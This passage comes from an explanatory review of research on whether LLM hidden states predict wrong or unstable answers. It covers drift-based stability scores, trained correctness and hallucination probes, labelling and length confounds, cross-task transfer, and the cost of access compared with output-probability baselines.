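1. For each query, record the hidden state at the last input token, just before the model starts to answer. Shi and colleagues do this in the last quarter of the layers and use a linear map to make the layers comparable.
2. Average the vectors for each kind of variation, so that each item has one vector for its paraphrases, one for its translations and so on.
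3. Remove the shift that all items share. Translating a question into French, for example, may move every item's vector in much the same way. The researchers fit a combination of rotation, scaling and displacement that best maps the French vectors back to the original ones. They fit it on other items, so that it can't be tailored to the one they are measuring.
4. Measure how far the item's corrected vector still is from its original vector, and divide by the typical distance between two items of the same kind, such as two facts about people's native languages.
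5. Take the median over the four kinds of variation and average it over the layers. Calling the result D, the score is:

LSS = 1 / (1 + D)

Suppose translation moves most vectors by (3, 0) but moves one fact's vector by (3, 0.5). After correction, that fact is still 0.5 from its original position. If two facts of this kind are typically 2 apart, and the other variations give the same result, D is 0.25 and LSS is 0.80. An LSS of 0.50 means the fact has moved as far as the typical distance between two facts.

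Their second measure, knowledge topology stability (KTS), applies to a whole group of related items. For each kind of variation, the researchers subtract the group's average vector, compute the cosine distance between every pair of items, and rank the pairs by distance. KTS is the rank correlation between the rankings for two kinds of variation. If the facts for Spain and Portugal are the closest pair in the original wording, followed by those for Norway and Sweden, a high KTS requires a similar order in French. KTS is 1 if the order is the same. Shi and colleagues required at least 100 shared items and found 200 more reliable for detailed comparisons.

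Replacing a fact with another of the same kind tests whether LSS responds to meaning. In the three models studied, this changed LSS by 0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for edits that kept the fact.

### Does drift predict a changed answer?

In their main test, Shi and colleagues selected items that a model answered correctly in the original wording. They computed LSS and KTS from all but one kind of variation, then measured accuracy on the remaining kind. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy was 83.8% for items with high LSS and 66.3% for items with low LSS. It was 90.1% for items with high KTS and 65.8% for items with low KTS.

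The larger difference for KTS is harder to interpret because every item in a group has the same score. If questions about native languages are easier than questions about birthplaces, their accuracy may drop less for reasons unrelated to stability. LSS can vary within a group, and the researchers tested it in a classifier that already accounted for the model, the group and the kind of variation. Adding the remaining drift improved the prediction of changed answers by only 1.20 AUROC points, or 0.012 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. When they deliberately removed the shared shift for the wrong kind of variation, the gain was 0.11 points and could have been due to chance. The drift therefore carries a little information about individual items.

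The sizes of the drifts suggest why. On factual questions, nine of the 16 models had an average LSS below 0.50. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407, which implies an average D of at least 1.46. Even after correction, facts had typically moved further than the distance between two different facts, yet the model still answered 81% of the queries correctly, so much of this movement must have been in directions that don't affect the answer. LSS counts movement in every direction equally, so it can't separate harmless from harmful changes.

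Averaging all queries of one kind also hides some of the movement. For Qwen2.5-3B, about 35% of the most extreme tenth of individual drifts did not appear as extreme in the averaged vector, compared with about 22% for the 7-billion-parameter version. This matters because a user asks one version of a question, and that version may be the unusual one.

Larger models were not reliably more stable. Between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 0.784 to 0.811 while LSS fell from 0.545 to 0.480. In the Llama models, LSS rose with size. These comparisons depend heavily on how LSS is computed. When it was computed from the hidden states without the linear map, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original, compared with 0.82 for the ranking of items.

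Shi and colleagues stress that stability doesn't imply correctness either. Gemma-3-1B solved only 2.2% of the mathematics queries but had an LSS of 0.684 on them, higher than the 0.565 of Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 75.6%.

They also tested whether late hidden states affect the answer. While a model processed a reworded question, they replaced its hidden state at the last input token with the state from the original question. Replacing the state in the last quarter of the layers led to the correct answer in 87% of cases, compared with 7% when the replacement came from a different fact of the same kind. In layers 40% to 50% of the way through the model, the figures were 38% and 36%.

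This shows that late states contain the answer, as expected, because the last hidden state at that position determines the probabilities of the first answer token. Copying that state from a question the model answered correctly comes close to copying the answer. The result supports measuring stability in late layers, but it doesn't show that LSS predicts which answers will change. The experiment by Hu and colleagues, which moved the state only halfway back, gives better evidence about the effect of drift.

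The main text doesn't compare LSS or KTS with output confidence, but an appendix compares them with a "strong output baseline". Adding both measures to this baseline raised the AUROC for predicting failures from 0.599 to 0.615 with Qwen2.5-3B, which is still weak, and from 0.715 to 0.733 with Qwen2.5-7B. Adding LSS alone raised it by only 0.002 with the larger model. Shi and colleagues don't say what the baseline contains, so it is unclear whether it includes perplexity or the logit margin.

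### Asking again

Computing LSS requires several versions of the question, and many other items to estimate the shared shift. Anyone who has those versions can ask the model each one and count how often the answers agree. LSS avoids generating the answers, but a short factual answer is only a few tokens long. The obvious comparison in Shi and colleagues' main test would therefore be between LSS and how often the model's answers to the same queries agree. A question that a model answers consistently across three kinds of variation will probably get the same answer in the fourth. Unless their unspecified baseline includes this agreement, they haven't shown that hidden states predict robustness better than the answers themselves.

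Testing an answer by rewording the question can also miss fragile answers. If 10% of possible rewordings would change an answer, five random rewordings would all leave it unchanged 59% of the time, and 17 rewordings would still do so 17% of the time. A few queries can identify very fragile answers, but many more are needed to find answers that few rewordings would change. A good predictor that needs only a single answer would be most useful for these.

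## Whether internal measures add anything to output probabilities

A model computes its output probabilities from its last hidden state, so its hidden states contain at least as much information as the probabilities do. An internal measure is useful only if it captures some of the information that the probabilities leave out. Measures with fixed formulas have shown modest gains at best. δ_TCB largely follows the top token's probability, StALT slightly outperforms maximum probability, and hidden-state drift between wordings improved one classifier by 1.20 AUROC points.

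Probes trained to distinguish the hidden states of right and wrong answers have shown much larger gains. Critics doubt that these gains come from detecting truth, because a probe can also rely on dataset style, answer length or question difficulty.

### Trained probes

Most probes are logistic regressions. They multiply each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability:

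P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · h + b)))

Choosing the weights θ and the constant b requires answers already marked right or wrong.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes with output-based scores on the same answers, using four Mistral and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models could answer in full sentences, and probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models. Its second column shows the best of six output-based scores: the mean logit, the lowest logit and P(True), each with and without a focus on the answer tokens.

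| Model and dataset | Best output-based score | Probe at end of question | Probe on answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama, WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The probe on the answer tokens beat the best output-based score by 0.04 to 0.33. But the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on marked answers to the same kind of question and the output-based scores had no training. The third column shows how much this training can matter. There the probe is used at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to get that question right. It still matched the best output-based score on TriviaQA with Mistral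 and easily beat it on WinoBias. WinoBias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person, and some of its sentences go against gender stereotypes about jobs. A probe might do well there just by recognising those sentences.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for 444 programming tasks. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the unit tests, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. A developer could use such a probe to send hard tasks to a stronger model, but the probe can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same task.

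Orgad and colleagues controlled for question difficulty by having the probe choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. This raised accuracy on all three datasets. For some groups of questions on which the model showed no preference for the right answer, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of choice in more detail. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on four subjects, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and added the correct answer by hand if it was missing. For each question, they took pairs of one right and one wrong answer and calculated the share in which a score ranked the right answer higher. When they asked Gemma 2 9B who produces the Volvo B58, a bus, sequence probability ranked only 3 of 8 pairs correctly because it strongly favoured BMW, which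 makes an engine called the B58. P(True) ranked 5 pairs correctly, and a probe ranked all 8 correctly.

The probe beat every output-based score for all three models and all four subjects. Its average relative improvement over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

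The practical benefit was smaller. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the most probable of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. Perfect selection among the samples would have reached 44.3%. The probe was trained on questions about the same four subjects, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would rank answers about other subjects.

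### Ready-made answers

Some of the highest probe scores come from tests in which the model reads an answer it did not write. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with false ones written by ChatGPT. In *PARALLAX* (2026), Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that just comparing the wording of the answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 on the same benchmark. Their probe, DRIFT, fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

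Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, also worked with paired examples. A plain logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.952 and performed about as well as twelve more complex designs, or better. Nearly all the signal lay in the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, and removing that one direction reduced detection to chance. The difference could be a simple signal of truth, but a consistent difference in style between right and wrong answers would produce the same result. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to paired examples.

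Hussain and Kantarcioglu give more weight to HaluBench, a set of question-answering examples from several fields. With Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe scored 0.91 there and average log-probability scored 0.56. They conclude that detection has to use internal representations. But they also trained a classifier on the mean, minimum, variance and trend of the token log-probabilities, and it scored 0.76, which closed more than half the gap. Text similarity alone scored 0.77, so wording may have helped both methods. HaluBench also had exactly 250 right and 250 wrong answers for all twelve models in the study. That would be unlikely if each model had written its own answers, so the models probably read ready-made answers here too.

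Papers report conflicting results on RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied documents and that experts then checked. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that no method scored above 0.57, although their table lists 0.78 for one. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 0.89 for its probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 examples, 400 of them for training, which may be too few for a probe with tens of thousands of weights.

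The higher figure is somewhat inflated as well. Error rates in RAGTruth differ between task types and between the models that wrote the texts. If summaries contain more errors than short answers, a probe that only detects whether a text is a summary will have an AUROC above 0.5. When *Grounding Probes* calculated the AUROC separately for each task type and averaged the results, it fell to 0.86.

### Labels and length

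A detector can also look good because the labels are wrong. Many studies mark answers with ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, and count anything above 0.3 as correct. If the reference is "George Washington" and the model gives both words in a correct 12-word sentence, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 12), or 0.29, so the answer counts as wrong. Any measure that rises with answer length will then seem to detect errors.

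*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this with Llama and Mistral models on three question-answering datasets, replacing ROUGE-L with the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini. One of the detectors was EigenScore, which samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states spread. With Mistral on Natural Questions, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.67. Perplexity fell even further, from 0.85 to 0.58, so bad labels flatter output-based scores as well. (The paper calls the second drop 45.9%, which divides it by the lower score. The usual calculation gives 31%.)

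EigenScore also had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with answer length. The table compares EigenScore with simpler scores when the prompt included five solved examples and GPT-4o-mini marked the answers. Each figure in the table is an average over the three datasets.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
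| Average length of several answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The internal measure did not score highest for either model, and with Mistral it did worse than a word count. Trained probes can also do worse than a measure of length. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested two probes for finding the step at which a model's reasoning went wrong. Both scored below a rule based on length in all 20 runs, even though about two thirds of the tests used reasoning that was in the training data for one of the probes.

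### New tasks

To see whether probes work on new kinds of questions, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the lowest logit among the answer tokens, which needs no training, usually did about as well or better. The scoring was generous to the probes because it counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, in case a probe had the right signal reversed. A user would need labeled answers from the new task to know when to reverse a probe.

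The exceptions were tasks that require similar skills. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found the same pattern with seven datasets. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions, but not between those and biology or mathematics. Neither training a probe on six datasets together nor searching for the best combination of six separate probes solved the problem for the seventh. Probes trained on all seven datasets, including the one being tested, performed nearly as well as probes specialised for that dataset. One probe can therefore cover several tasks if developers have answers from each task marked as correct or incorrect.

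Azizian and colleagues explain the failures by the directions of the probes' weights θ. Probes with more similar directions transferred better, but similarity accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC they lost. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared three multiple-choice tasks in five models and found no cosine similarity above 0.31. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Azizian and colleagues' main model would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a value of 0.3 suggests that the tasks have something in common, though not enough for a reliable detector. Both papers therefore overstate the case when they describe such directions as roughly orthogonal.

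### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

A probe and perplexity may detect the same errors, so comparing their AUROCs doesn't show how much the probe adds. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple regression could recover much of a sentence's log-probability from the hidden states, and that adding log-probability to a grammar probe's inputs barely improved the probe. A probe for correctness may likewise rely partly on the model's confidence.

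A fairer test is to fit two classifiers to a model's own answers. One uses everything visible from outside the model, including token probabilities, length and text, and the other uses the same information plus the hidden states. The difference in their AUROC on new questions, reported with a confidence interval, measures what the hidden states add. Ideally, the test would also use new tasks and compare answers to the same question, so that differences in question difficulty can't explain the gain.

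Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran most of this test on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to give the catalogue number of a hacking technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The other was multiple choice. The baseline combined the chosen answer, its format, its text, the question, and signals including token probabilities and agreement among samples.

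| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 (0.026 to 0.052) |

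Hidden states added something in all four cases, but less than you might expect from their AUROCs. The first task left little room for improvement. With Qwen, the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, probably because the same invented numbers appeared in the training and test data, so a classifier could memorise them.

The multiple-choice gains are more informative, but they depend on the baseline and the type of probe. Llama usually explained its choice, and the baseline in the last row includes that explanation. When the baseline had only the text of the chosen option, the gain was 0.060, so about a third of that gain came from information anyone could read in the reply. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network cut Qwen's gain to 0.005, with an interval that included zero. Li and colleagues trained and tested on different questions from the same tasks, so these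 gains may not carry over to new tasks.

Including the text in the baseline also guards against a probe that judges the answer itself instead of reading what the model has computed. A powerful probe could learn to do this because a hidden state contains much of the text so far. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, tested for this. He trained a language model on programs for a simulated robot and used a probe to read the robot's direction from the hidden states. Then he changed what the instructions meant. If the probe had been working out the direction from the program, it should have adapted to the new meanings. It did not, which suggests that the model itself had been tracking the robot's direction.

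*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states predict correctness better than the text does, using a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. The test used only the first 48 tokens of each answer, so all the excerpts were the same length, and none of the 412 answers had stated a result by that point. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76. A classifier that read the question and the 48 tokens scored 0.64, and the mean and lowest log-probabilities scored 0.52. The probe's lead over the text classifier was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.21, which is wide because only 45 of the answers were wrong. The comparison also put the log-probabilities at a disadvantage, because they covered only the opening of each answer and not the result.

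### Errors among confident answers

An internal measure would be most valuable for detecting wrong answers that have low perplexity, but an AUROC over all answers may not show whether it does this. In an invented example with 1,000 answers, 100 have high perplexity, of which 80 are wrong, and 900 have low perplexity, of which 90 are wrong. An internal measure that flags exactly the 100 high-perplexity answers has an overall AUROC of 0.72, but it adds no information beyond perplexity and misses all 90 wrong answers with low perplexity.

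Now suppose that another measure flags half of the wrong low-perplexity answers and a tenth of the right ones. It flags 45 wrong answers and 81 right ones, so 36% of the 126 flagged answers are wrong. A reviewer who checked those 126 answers would find 45 errors, compared with about 13 if the reviewer checked 126 of the 900 answers at random. The error rate is 5.8% among the 774 answers without a flag, compared with 10% among all 900. The measure is clearly useful, even though its AUROC among the low-perplexity answers is only 0.70.

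The benefit depends on how common confident errors are. If only 9 of the 900 answers were wrong, fewer than 5% of the flagged answers would be errors. Precise estimates also require many answers marked as right or wrong. With 90 errors in the test, a measured detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, come closest to running this test on real models. They argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about a subject, rather than whether the result is true. For example, the same association between Barack Obama and Chicago may lead a model to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there.

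To identify such errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token distribution changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. About 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors were associated. Associated errors were most common for popular subjects, and the model's predictions were about as concentrated for these errors as for correct answers. The table shows how well three scores separated each kind of error from correct answers.

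| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, other | Mistral, associated | Mistral, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Cheang and colleagues emphasise that the probe did much worse on associated errors, and the figures support them. The popularity row adds to their case, because the number of people who visit a subject's Wikipedia page predicted the other errors about as well as the model's own confidence did. That confidence may therefore largely reflect how familiar the subject is.

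But the results also support using probes, which added most where answer probability failed. On associated errors, answer probability was no better than guessing, and the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.20 for Llama and 0.17 for Mistral. On the other errors, it was higher by only 0.07 and 0.03. The probe's AUROC of 0.69 for Llama on associated errors is close to that of the useful measure in the invented example. These results agree with those of Simhi and colleagues, where a probe-based method did better on confident errors.

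The study's probe was trained on 1,000 associated errors about similar facts, and a developer would first have to find such errors. The probe also used the last layer's hidden state, which determines the full next-token distribution. It outperformed the probability of one answer, but a classifier trained on the full distribution might do as well. That would matter little to someone with access to the model, but the result doesn't prove that earlier layers contain information missing from that distribution.

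### Access and cost

The scores a user can compute depend on what the model's provider makes available. The table lists what each kind of score requires.

| Score | What the user needs | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more answers |
| Perplexity or lowest token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Classifier on token probabilities | Token probabilities, marked answers | Almost none |
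| Probe on the model's hidden states | The model's weights, marked answers | A small calculation |
| Probe on another model's hidden states | Text, an open model's weights, marked answers | One pass through the other model |

Commercial interfaces expose probabilities for no more than the 20 most likely tokens, and a provider can withhold even those. These probabilities are enough to compute perplexity when the chosen token is among the 20, but far too few to reconstruct a hidden state. Outsiders can compute hidden states only if the model's weights are public, because they need to run the model. A provider could run a probe on its own model and show users the result.

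*Grounding Probes* uses an open "observer" model to read text that another model wrote, and fits a probe to the observer's hidden states instead of the writing model's. Switching to a different observer takes under an hour of computing on one data-centre GPU, plus fitting a new probe. The method can find claims that the source documents don't support. But it doesn't examine the internal states of the model that wrote the text, so its result is more like a second model's assessment of the text than a measure of the first model's confidence.

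Running a probe takes little compute. On Hussain and Kantarcioglu's hardware, a simple probe took 0.11 seconds per answer, and the classifier on log-probabilities took 0.002 seconds. Most of the 0.11 seconds must be software overhead, since the probe only multiplies and adds a few thousand numbers. Checking agreement among samples took ten more passes through the model.

The larger burden is collecting marked answers. Gekhman and colleagues used about 2,000 training questions for four kinds of fact, and the transfer results suggest that a developer would need a new set for each substantially different task. *Grounding Probes* adds that a probe works only with one model, one layer and one level of numerical precision, so a developer who replaces the model has to fit the probe again. Perplexity requires marked answers only to choose a cutoff.
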